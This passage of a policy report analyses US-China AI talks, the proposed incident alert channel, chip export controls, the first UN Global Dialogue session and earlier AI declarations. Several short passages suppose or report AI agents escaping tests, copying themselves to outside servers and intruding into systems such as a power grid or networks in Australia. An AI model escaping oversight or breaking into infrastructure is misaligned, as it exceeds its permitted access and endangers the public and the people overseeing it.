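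But a promise alone may not be very persuasive. Even a country that plans to stay silent does better if the other shares (3 instead of 2), so it would make the same promise as an honest one. Naming the people on duty, running drills or sending a small first warning should be more convincing, because a country that planned to stay silent would have less reason to do these things. It also helps if warnings reveal less. If being the only one to share were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

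In the slowdown game, each country decides whether to slow its AI development or race ahead.

| | China slows | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a country always scores higher by racing. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other side slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Talking doesn't change this, because a country that fully believed the other's promise to slow down would still gain 2 points by racing.

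Repeating the game can change the outcome. Suppose each side slows down until it catches the other racing, then races forever. Let w be the weight a country puts on the next round, so that with w = 0.9 a point next round is worth 0.9 points now. If both sides keep slowing down, each gets 3 points a round, worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w) in total. A country that races first gets 5 points once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Slowing down is at least as good as racing when w is 1/2 or more.

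If cheating goes unseen for four rounds, the cheater collects 5 four times before the other side retaliates. The deal then holds only if w⁴ is at least 1/2, so w must be about 0.84 or more. If a round lasts three months, a point a year from now must be worth at least half as much as a point today. A government that thinks a year's head start could settle the AI race for good would not meet that condition. Verification matters so much for a slowdown because it shortens the time in which a side can gain by cheating, which allows a deal to hold between less patient governments. But the checks also need to be accurate, since with permanent retaliation a single false alarm would end the deal.

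### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls the outcomes modest.

One problem was that the delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania was in charge on the Chinese side.

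The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, whereas Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks to its security. This contrast may be slightly too strong, because China's science ministry, internet regulator and industry ministry took part in supporting roles. But with diplomats in the lead, the two sides would have found it hard to discuss in depth how either country tests its models.

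In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the new talks began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The understanding resembles the warning game more than the slowdown game. Neither leader has an obvious reason to let a computer make that decision, so each could make the promise without giving up much. Neither could check the other's command system, which would matter more if either had a stronger reason to cheat.

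The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. A person who briefed the incoming Trump team urged them to continue the talks but found them uninterested and "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That explains most of the gap that followed, but probably not all of it, because Biden stayed in office for eight months after the Geneva meeting without holding a second round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on AI.

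### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that the model alarmed both governments and that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that the leaders had agreed during the visit to a dialogue between their governments (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). Trump was vaguer. He told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026).

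Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would lead the later talks, was more specific. He said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is a promising subject for rivals, since neither government gains if a criminal gang obtains a model that can break into banks. No such protocol has appeared in the public accounts of the later summits.

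Bessent also said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times said instead that Trump was making a tactical gesture before the midterm elections. He said Washington wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost" while refusing to compromise on technology and export controls, the subjects China cared about. Each man had reasons to present his own side as stronger or more sincere. In both accounts, the summit had not required either country to give up anything important.

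Expectations for the follow-up were low. In July, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, predicted that a first meeting might settle some basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). That would have been useful, because a warning system needs some agreement on which models it covers.

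### The September talks and two versions of one agreement

On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately accept, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry later called this round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 (*商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026).

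Putting trade officials in charge has advantages. Bessent and He are senior, they meet often, and each has a direct counterpart, which the delegations in Geneva lacked. But the arrangement ties talks on AI safety to tariffs. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks may stop too. The talks also depend heavily on Bessent, so if he left, they could end, as the Geneva channel did.

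Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published their results separately. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the fact sheet's terms on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese terms.

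| | American version | Chinese version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
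| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | No mention of this term |

The two texts match on the main points, which is good evidence that both governments agreed to a dialogue and a channel. But they use different terms for the technology, although the White House presented its term, "super intelligence," as one both sides had accepted. The difference is only one of wording if that is just Trump's preferred term for AI. But if it means only the most advanced systems, Beijing might count an accident involving an ordinary AI agent as an incident when Washington would not. Neither text settles which meaning applies, so the two countries sought a reciprocal commitment (level 4) before they had a shared term for its subject (level 2).

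*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described China's one-page statement as "light on details". But the statement also included a plan for the two countries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That could be just as important for AI, since an army on alert may have only minutes to decide whether a failing computer system is the start of an attack.

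### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent gave the fullest account of Washington's aims in a speech in New York on 10 November, a week before he left for the next summit, in Shenzhen. He said the summit would advance the new dialogue, meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

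Sharing methods for testing models would go further than anything in the September texts and could lead to a common practice (level 3). But China's public summary did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen gathering opened, neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange.

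Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and they did discuss AI. Three accounts of the result have appeared:

- Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
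- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

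None of this amounts to a session of the dialogue the two governments had promised, with officials working through an agenda, and no public record of a separate session had emerged by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Either way, the public results include neither the testing practices Bessent had expected nor any further details of the incident channel.

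If the military pledge exists in the form Bessent described, it is the most substantial result of the Shenzhen meeting. It would be broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include it. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with the pledge but does not commit China's armed forces to anything specific.

Bessent's own wording also varied within one interview. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would seem to cover a missile defence system that fires automatically because a human would be too slow. He later said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A navy could automate a great deal and still comply with that. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how the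 understanding will work.

Trump's statements in Shenzhen and Washington suggest that he could accept minimum guardrails but not a slowdown. In September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and on the day he met Xi he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology. The two leaders are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

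### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most practical product of the talks so far. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily misread a cyber incident caused by AI as deliberate escalation. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and could not tell from the traffic alone whether it was deliberate. A quick message from Washington over the channel, identifying the agent and explaining how to block it, could prevent a crisis.

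For that to happen, the company has to notice the escape and tell its government. An official with enough authority then has to decide the case is serious and send a message to someone in Beijing who is awake and can read it, and that person has to believe it. The two governments have published almost nothing about any of these steps.

The first problem is that, as Berkowitz noted, it isn't clear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel. It might cover a model that copies itself to an outside server, or only events that cause damage. The question is urgent because the public did not hear of the OpenAI agent's June 2026 intrusion in Australia until September. A rule that covered only proven damage could leave out the early stages of an escape, when a warning would be most useful, but a very broad rule would overwhelm the officials on duty with minor reports.

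EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either government should do after a warning arrives. The governments have not given a response time either. The Treasury and China's economic officials lead the talks, but neither seems well suited to running a line that may be needed at any hour. The public texts do not require anyone to use the channel, and Bessent spoke only of a direct way for either government to notify the other. Unless the private terms go further, the channel is not yet a reciprocal commitment.

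Some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison mainly shows what a more complete arrangement looks like. The 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of certain accidents with nuclear weapons. Those accidents were much easier to define than AI incidents, though, because an unexplained nuclear detonation is hard to mistake for anything else. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that the United States and China lack shared criteria for AI incidents and a common understanding of how to respond.

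Even with a hotline, one side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries had already promised a hotline in their 2015 agreement on cyber theft. So there is a fair chance that at least one side doubts the other will use this one properly, and in the warning game that doubt is enough to keep both silent.

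The remedies would require less of both governments than a slowdown. The two governments could agree on five or six examples of incidents that require a warning, name a duty office on each side and hold a drill twice a year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested, according to EconoTimes, that cooperation could begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Sharing it would also lower the threshold in the warning game.

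### How chip export controls affect trust

The United States restricts which AI chips American companies can sell to China. It argues that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces and its AI developers, while China sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold it back. The dispute has continued throughout the AI talks, and Brookings lists it among the issues the two governments need to address.

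Both countries eased their controls a little around the May summit. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of scholars hosted at Stanford, notes that Washington relaxed some restrictions, including on Nvidia's H200 chip, and that China suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. The American Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. But Asia Times reported that Nvidia had not yet delivered any, because Beijing was urging companies to choose domestic chips. Six months later, Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders". This probably limited the goodwill the concession created, since China had decided not to rely on chips that Washington could cut off again.

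On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip that China could buy. The Chinese commentator in Asia Times had predicted that Washington would return to containment after the midterms, and the new restrictions came thirteen days after the vote. The timing fits the prediction but doesn't prove that the earlier talks were insincere.

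American officials can argue that the controls make talks more productive. If Bessent is right that Beijing agreed to talk because the United States was ahead, then protecting that lead also preserves China's reason to talk. The United States might also be more willing to slow down if it felt secure. This argument has some merit, but the lead is a weak basis for a slowdown because China would be agreeing to stay behind. China could reasonably ask for chips in return, and Bessent's officials have excluded that subject from the talks.

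The controls need not prevent simpler deals. The two governments agreed on the incident channel without discussing chips, and Xi received Trump warmly in the same week as the new restrictions. But the restrictions could make the channel less effective. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model on American chips it was not supposed to have, and the model escaped, an honest warning might reveal the hardware and lead to new sanctions, so officials would have a strong reason to say nothing. A promise not to use warnings as evidence in export control cases would weaken that reason, if Congress and the Commerce Department would accept it.

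A verified slowdown would suffer more, because inspectors would have to count chips, which would show China's rival where its shortages are and how it gets around them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and the change of power in Congress to test the improved relationship. With so many disputes at once, it is impossible to say how much of the distrust comes from chips alone.

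### Do the direct talks help the UN or replace it?

The most hopeful precedent is climate change. In November 2014, the United States and China jointly announced their targets for greenhouse gas emissions, which helped bring about the Paris Agreement a year later. Beijing may be open to the same sequence if Geopolitechs is right that it thinks of the AI talks in similar terms. But both governments wanted a global agreement in 2014, whereas the White House does not want one on AI in 2026.

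Still, some of the results could be useful in the Dialogue even if the United States does not change its position. The best candidate is a definition of a serious incident. If the United States and China published an agreed definition, other governments would have good reason to adopt it, since most frontier AI comes from those two countries. The co-chairs could put it on the agenda in New York in May 2027, when governments are supposed to look for common understandings. Shared methods for testing models could spread in the same way.

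Other governments also need warnings, which the incident channel does not provide. It connects only Washington and Beijing, but an escaped agent can turn up anywhere, as Australia found out. The public texts include no statement that either power would warn a third country. A system that warns any affected government would suit a forum with universal membership much better than a private line between rivals would. The Dialogue could at least discuss what such a system should contain, though another body would have to run it.

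The direct talks could instead crowd out the UN. They let Washington argue that it is already dealing with the dangers, and they give Beijing a more valuable audience than UN ambassadors. The Chinese commentator in Asia Times accused the United States of using the talks to push through global AI rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Nothing the two governments have published comes close to a set of global rules. But if they did settle the important terms between themselves, developing countries would be left to comment on a finished text, as they have complained of for years.

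So far, the direct talks have not replaced the Dialogue. They deal with promises between the two powers, which the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate, and the reported pledge on military AI is outside the Dialogue's subject matter. The talks haven't helped the Dialogue much either, because they have produced little in writing to share with it. China says it will use both channels, and it could easily show this by bringing its own proposed list of reportable incidents to the Dialogue in New York. The United States could do the same without endorsing the Dialogue.

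## What the first session in Geneva produced

The first session is the only direct evidence so far of how the Dialogue works with both the United States and China attending. Governments adopted no text in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, because the mandate did not provide for one. The session produced speeches, a summary by the co-chairs and a few UN projects, and it left the second session with a harder task.

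### Two crowded days

After the opening ceremony on Monday, the Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report, and governments and other participants then made statements. The United Nations timetable divided the four themes into two pairs of simultaneous sessions. On Monday afternoon, one session covered AI's opportunities and wider effects, and the other covered gaps in capacity and access. On Tuesday morning, one covered safe and interoperable AI, and the other covered human rights and oversight, so a delegation with only one AI specialist had to choose between safety and human rights.

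Governments had about three and a half hours of plenary time for their statements. According to the United Nations transcript of the second day, the co-chairs closed the speakers' list while some countries were still waiting to speak, and apologised to them. Delegations could email their statements for publication instead.

Attendance counts differ widely. The co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the closing ceremony, one co-chair spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) also uses the figure of 4,200 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which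 reports a conversation with the co-chairs just after the session, gives only 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

The 4,200 figure is probably the number of people who registered, and 3,000 the number who came. The figure of 2,200 is harder to explain, though it may be an early count. The summary's numbers are the safest to use, since the co-chairs had two months to check them and the UN's website also gives 163 countries, or 84 percent of the UN's members.

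### How Washington and Beijing took part

Katie Strickland of the White House science office spoke for the United States on the second day. She said governments could speed up AI adoption by using it themselves and by building public trust. On security, she argued that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was agile enough, because companies, unlike governments, know where AI is heading. She also offered to share American AI with partner countries.

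Strickland did not repeat the attack on the UN that her superior, Michael Kratsios, had made in New Delhi five months earlier. But she never mentioned the UN, the Dialogue or global governance, and most of her speech sounded like commercial promotion. The transcript shows that the United States took part in Geneva, although Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the Digital Futures Lab, writing for the Global Network Initiative, describe it as absent. They also call the American role "peripheral", which seems fair.

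Ambassador Jia Guide spoke for China about digital sovereignty and each country's right to choose its AI products. Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese speaker was a minister, although many smaller countries sent one. China's views also reached the Dialogue through two group statements, one from the Group of 77 and China and the other from the Group of Friends on capacity-building.

Neither group statement mentions human rights, as EJIL: Talk! points out, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law. Japan also left human rights out of its statement, and India, Indonesia and Mozambique, all members of the Group of 77, endorsed them in their own speeches, so the split was not simply between democracies and their critics. The group's silence may reflect what its members could agree on with China more than what each of them thinks. This matters for 2027, when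 the group will probably negotiate as a bloc again.

The session produced no agreed text, so each side could describe it as it liked. António Guterres called for an inclusive and beneficial system of AI governance in his opening speech. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) attributed that call to the Dialogue itself, which has no means of adopting a position.

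### What the co-chairs' summary asks for

The co-chairs, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development and also has wide-ranging social, economic and ethical effects, so its opportunities need weighing against its risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
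2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Investment, cooperation and access to technology are "therefore essential".
3. Human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harms, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Closer cooperation is needed to make approaches interoperable and existing initiatives more coherent, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for this.

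These four paragraphs don't give anyone a task or a deadline. The co-chairs call investment essential without naming an investor, an amount or a date. A government can "consider" human rights without changing what it does. The fourth point is partly circular, because it includes the need "to identify areas of possible convergence" among the things on which views are converging.

The co-chairs also identified the areas of convergence themselves, and no government signed their assessment. They included human rights, even though the largest group of states had left the subject out of its statement.

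Safety is the most striking omission. One of the four themes covered both safety and interoperability, but only interoperability appears in the fourth point. The four paragraphs never use the word "safety" or mention frontier models, testing or incident reports. Guterres had named four priorities in Geneva, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Of these, only capacity is among the areas of convergence.

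Participants did discuss safety. In his closing speech, Tammsaar said that morning's talks had covered a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. He also said that the world lacked "practical mechanisms" for governing AI more than it lacked principles, but the four areas of convergence are nearly all principles.

This caution was meant to keep every member state on board, which the Center on International Cooperation notes took careful political work, even in the choice of themes. A more specific list might have led some governments to reject the process before its second session. Almost any government can accept the resulting text, so it gives little idea of what governments would accept if they had to give something up.

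### Capacity first or safety first?

The emphasis on capacity matches the priorities of governments, which ranked it first in the consultations before the session, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, according to Tanner and colleagues.

According to Aneja and Gupta, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. The demand for safety therefore probably did not come only from Europe and North America.

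The speeches in Geneva also suggest that many governments see capacity as a condition for safety. Malawi's minister described an "impossible choice" between unacceptable risks and being left behind, because his country has to meet the same high standards as others without their scale. Indonesia's minister put the same idea as "capacity before compliance". This request is reasonable if it means help with testing and oversight, but less so if it lets governments put off every rule until they feel ready.

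Several countries made proposals that would serve both aims. Chile suggested an international network of sandboxes (controlled settings where regulators let companies test new systems) under common rules. Zimbabwe proposed that countries recognise each other's standards for AI ethics and pledge to make their systems interoperable by default. Either idea could produce a common practice (level 3), but the Dialogue had no procedure for taking them up, so they will remain proposals unless a group of countries pursues them.

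Funding is still missing. Pakistan and Zimbabwe both backed the global fund for AI that Guterres proposed. When a journalist at the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026) asked how large the fund would be and when it would start, Guterres had not yet sent his recommendations to the General Assembly. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The four areas of convergence include neither an amount of funding nor a way to measure progress.

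### What participants and critics made of it

Supporters mostly praised the session for letting poorer countries be heard. At the Brookings discussion two weeks later, more than one participant called it the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance. The Maldives' minister said small countries had not come "to be a footnote", and López returned to the phrase when she closed the session.

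The session gave governments a public hearing, which has some value even without a decision. Ministers from Chad and Somalia rarely address the same meeting as the president of Microsoft, and a government that has explained its needs in public can refer back to them later. However, many of these countries had already made the same requests in the 2025 negotiations on the Dialogue, so it is hard to show that the session changed anyone's mind.

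Other participants in the Brookings discussion thought that the talk had stayed abstract. Aneja and Gupta are harsher, arguing that speakers discussed harms without identifying the companies and governments responsible, and largely left out domestic surveillance and the use of AI in war. The mandate excludes military AI, which partly explains why speakers said little about war, but it doesn't rule out surveillance. The criticism doesn't fit every speech, since Richardson, in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, recalls several leaders warning that the top AI companies were moving towards systems that improve themselves with less human control.

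Civil society groups complained most about the process. Aneja and Gupta wrote in August that it was unclear how far anyone would use the suggestions in the written submissions. Participants at the Global Network Initiative's follow-up event asked for more transparency about who shapes the agenda and the inputs. The complaint seems justified, because a group that can't trace its submission can't tell whether the co-chairs rejected it or never read it. The co-chairs could address much of this with little effort by publishing a short table of the main requests and what became of each.

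A partial check is possible in one case. Five civil society coalitions published their requests in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) on 31 July, more than five weeks before the summary appeared. They wanted the co-chairs to:

- make a "precautionary approach" the baseline for developing AI
- call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring
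- state that international human rights law already applies to AI
- call for cooperation on who is legally liable when AI does harm

None of these is among the four areas of convergence, although human rights and children do appear there in softer language. This doesn't prove that the co-chairs ignored the coalitions, since many governments would have opposed a call for moratoria and reporting convergence on one would have been misleading. The coalitions also said that they had few opportunities to talk to governments directly. Adding more would be easier than changing the text, but a two-day meeting has little time for them.

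### From Geneva to the Security Council

In New York that September, about two-thirds of the speeches in the General Debate mentioned AI, most often in connection with control, accountability and fair access. These speakers ranged from Trump, who attacked international oversight, to leaders who want binding rules, so the widespread attention to AI doesn't mean that governments agree on how to govern it.

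On 23 September, France's foreign minister chaired a ministerial briefing of the Security Council on frontier AI. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Members also had a real case to discuss, the escape of OpenAI's agents, on which the Scientific Panel had just published a brief.

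The center describes the two powers as answering "from opposite positions". Kratsios came in person to warn against any drift towards global governance. His presence suggests that Washington takes the Council more seriously than the Dialogue, to which it had sent one of his advisers. This makes sense because the Council, unlike the Dialogue, can impose binding duties on all member states. But the United States and China can each veto any decision to do so.

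The Council's meeting still filled a gap left by the Dialogue, a universal forum on AI governance that had met for two days without listing safety among its areas of convergence. Eleven weeks later, 15 governments discussed at the Council how humans might lose control of AI. If governments come to treat the Council as the place to discuss serious risks, the Dialogue could end up mainly as a forum for development.

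### How far the results go

On the five-level scale, most of what came out of Geneva and New York is an exchange of views.

| Result | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeches in Geneva and the General Debate | 1 | Governments explained their policies. |
| The four areas of convergence | 1, with a start on 2 | The co-chairs found common themes, but governments agreed on no definitions. |
| The Scientific Panel's presentation | 2, if governments use it | All delegations heard the same findings. |
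| The UN AI Resource Hub | 1 | It lists more than 1,000 UN projects, with a new page on training and fellowships. |
| The capacity-building network | Possibly 3 | Its centres have agreed how to work together but have no results yet. |
| Guterres's child safety pledge | Possibly 3 | It would count if companies or governments changed what they do. |
| The Security Council briefing | 1 | Members stated their positions. |

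The session produced no reciprocal commitments (level 4) and didn't require the United States or China to change its behaviour. These results are modest, which is unsurprising for a first meeting with no power to negotiate. The roadmap by Camelli and de Mooij calls for consulting, mapping and an agreed list of subjects in the first six months. The session did the consulting and some of the mapping but didn't produce the list.

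### What depends on New York in 2027

The second session has a larger task than the first, because its co-chairs must also lead the consultations on common understandings for the review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues say the review will take place in May, together with the session, but the Center on International Cooperation says it will be in September 2027. If it is in September, diplomats would have about four months after the session to finish a text.

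Even so, time is short. López and Tammsaar had 248 days between their appointment and the Geneva session, and they only had to organise the meeting and summarise it. Their successors have 199 days before their own session, and they also have to help nearly 200 governments agree on something. In a September analysis, the Center on International Cooperation argued that the Dialogue's universal membership makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

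Protecting children is probably the easiest place to start. It is the only one of the four areas of convergence that addresses a specific harm. Guterres has proposed a pledge on it, and Strickland included it in her description of American policy. But agreement could break down over the details. Strickland also said that American policy should prevent censorship, while Indonesia keeps children under 16 off high-risk platforms, which have reportedly deactivated 5 million accounts in five months. The United States might well object to a common understanding that recommended similar limits for American companies.

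Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, while the Scientific Panel's mandate runs for three years. If the General Assembly did not renew the Dialogue, the panel would still write reports but would lose the meeting at which it presents them.

Washington could not end the Dialogue alone, because a majority of the Assembly can renew it, just as a majority appointed the Scientific Panel's members over American opposition. Renewal therefore seems likely if developing countries still value the Dialogue. Its role after renewal is less certain. If the consultations produce a useful text, supporters can ask for a stronger mandate. If they fail, the Dialogue will not have completed its first real assignment, but many governments might still keep it because taking part requires so little of them.

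Some participants in the Brookings discussion said the path forward was unclear partly because of the coming change of Secretary-General. Guterres has personally promoted the child safety pledge, the global fund and the capacity-building network, all of which are unfinished. His successor may give them less staff time and attention. The United States and China could each veto candidates for the job, so anyone who wanted it had good reason to be careful about AI.

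## What earlier AI summits and declarations achieved

The Dialogue has met only once, so it is too early to say whether it will change what governments and companies do. Earlier AI declarations have had more time to take effect, and most of them are non-binding too. Of the 103 AI governance documents in the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, only six are legally binding: the EU's AI Act and its 2026 amendment, three national laws, and one treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

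| Effort | United States and China | Main promise | Who checks | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD and G20 principles, 2019 | Both endorsed the G20 version; only the United States belongs to the OECD | Support fair, transparent and accountable AI | The OECD tracks national policies | Later laws borrowed the OECD's definition of AI |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | China adopted it; the United States was not a member | Protect human rights and avoid uses such as mass surveillance | Governments report on themselves | UNESCO helped dozens of countries assess their readiness for AI |
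| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The United States backed it; China is not in the G7 | Developers manage risks throughout a system's life | Companies report on themselves to the OECD | 25 reports in the first round |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Both signed | Study the risks of frontier AI together | Nobody | New safety institutes and an international scientific report |
| Seoul declaration, May 2024 | Only the United States signed | Make national rules interoperable and link safety institutes | Nobody | A network of institutes, without China |
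| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Companies from both countries signed | Publish safety frameworks, and stop if the risks are too high | Non-profits and academics, unofficially | Twelve of twenty companies published frameworks |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | The United States signed but has not ratified; China has not signed | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Members report to a conference of the parties | It binds only countries that ratify it |
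| Paris statement, February 2025 | Only China signed | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | Nobody | The Current AI partnership started at the summit |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Both signed | Spread AI's benefits through voluntary projects | Nobody | Nothing measurable yet |

### Two powers, four summits

Despite their rivalry, the United States and China have both endorsed the G20 principles, the Bletchley declaration, the New Delhi declaration and the two UN resolutions of 2024. China signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul declaration and signed again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul but refused to sign in Paris.

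The Bletchley Declaration probably asked more of the United States and China than any other summit declaration. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and its signatories agreed to study those risks together. But it didn't require anyone to limit a model or allow an inspection.

The New Delhi declaration is the best recent sign of what both the United States and China will accept. Published counts of its signatories differ, mainly because some countries joined late. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations adopted it on 21 February 2026. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*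 (2026). The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it seems to date from between those counts. The final total is therefore 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

The declaration requires very little of its signatories. In each of its seven thematic parts, they mention at least one voluntary project or set of guidelines, such as a shared collection of testing tools, and usually just "take note" of it. They call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but never use the word "safety", which had been in the name of the Bletchley summit. Michael Kratsios welcomed that change of emphasis in New Delhi, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Because the declaration didn't call for global governance, the United States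 could endorse it one day after he rejected the idea.

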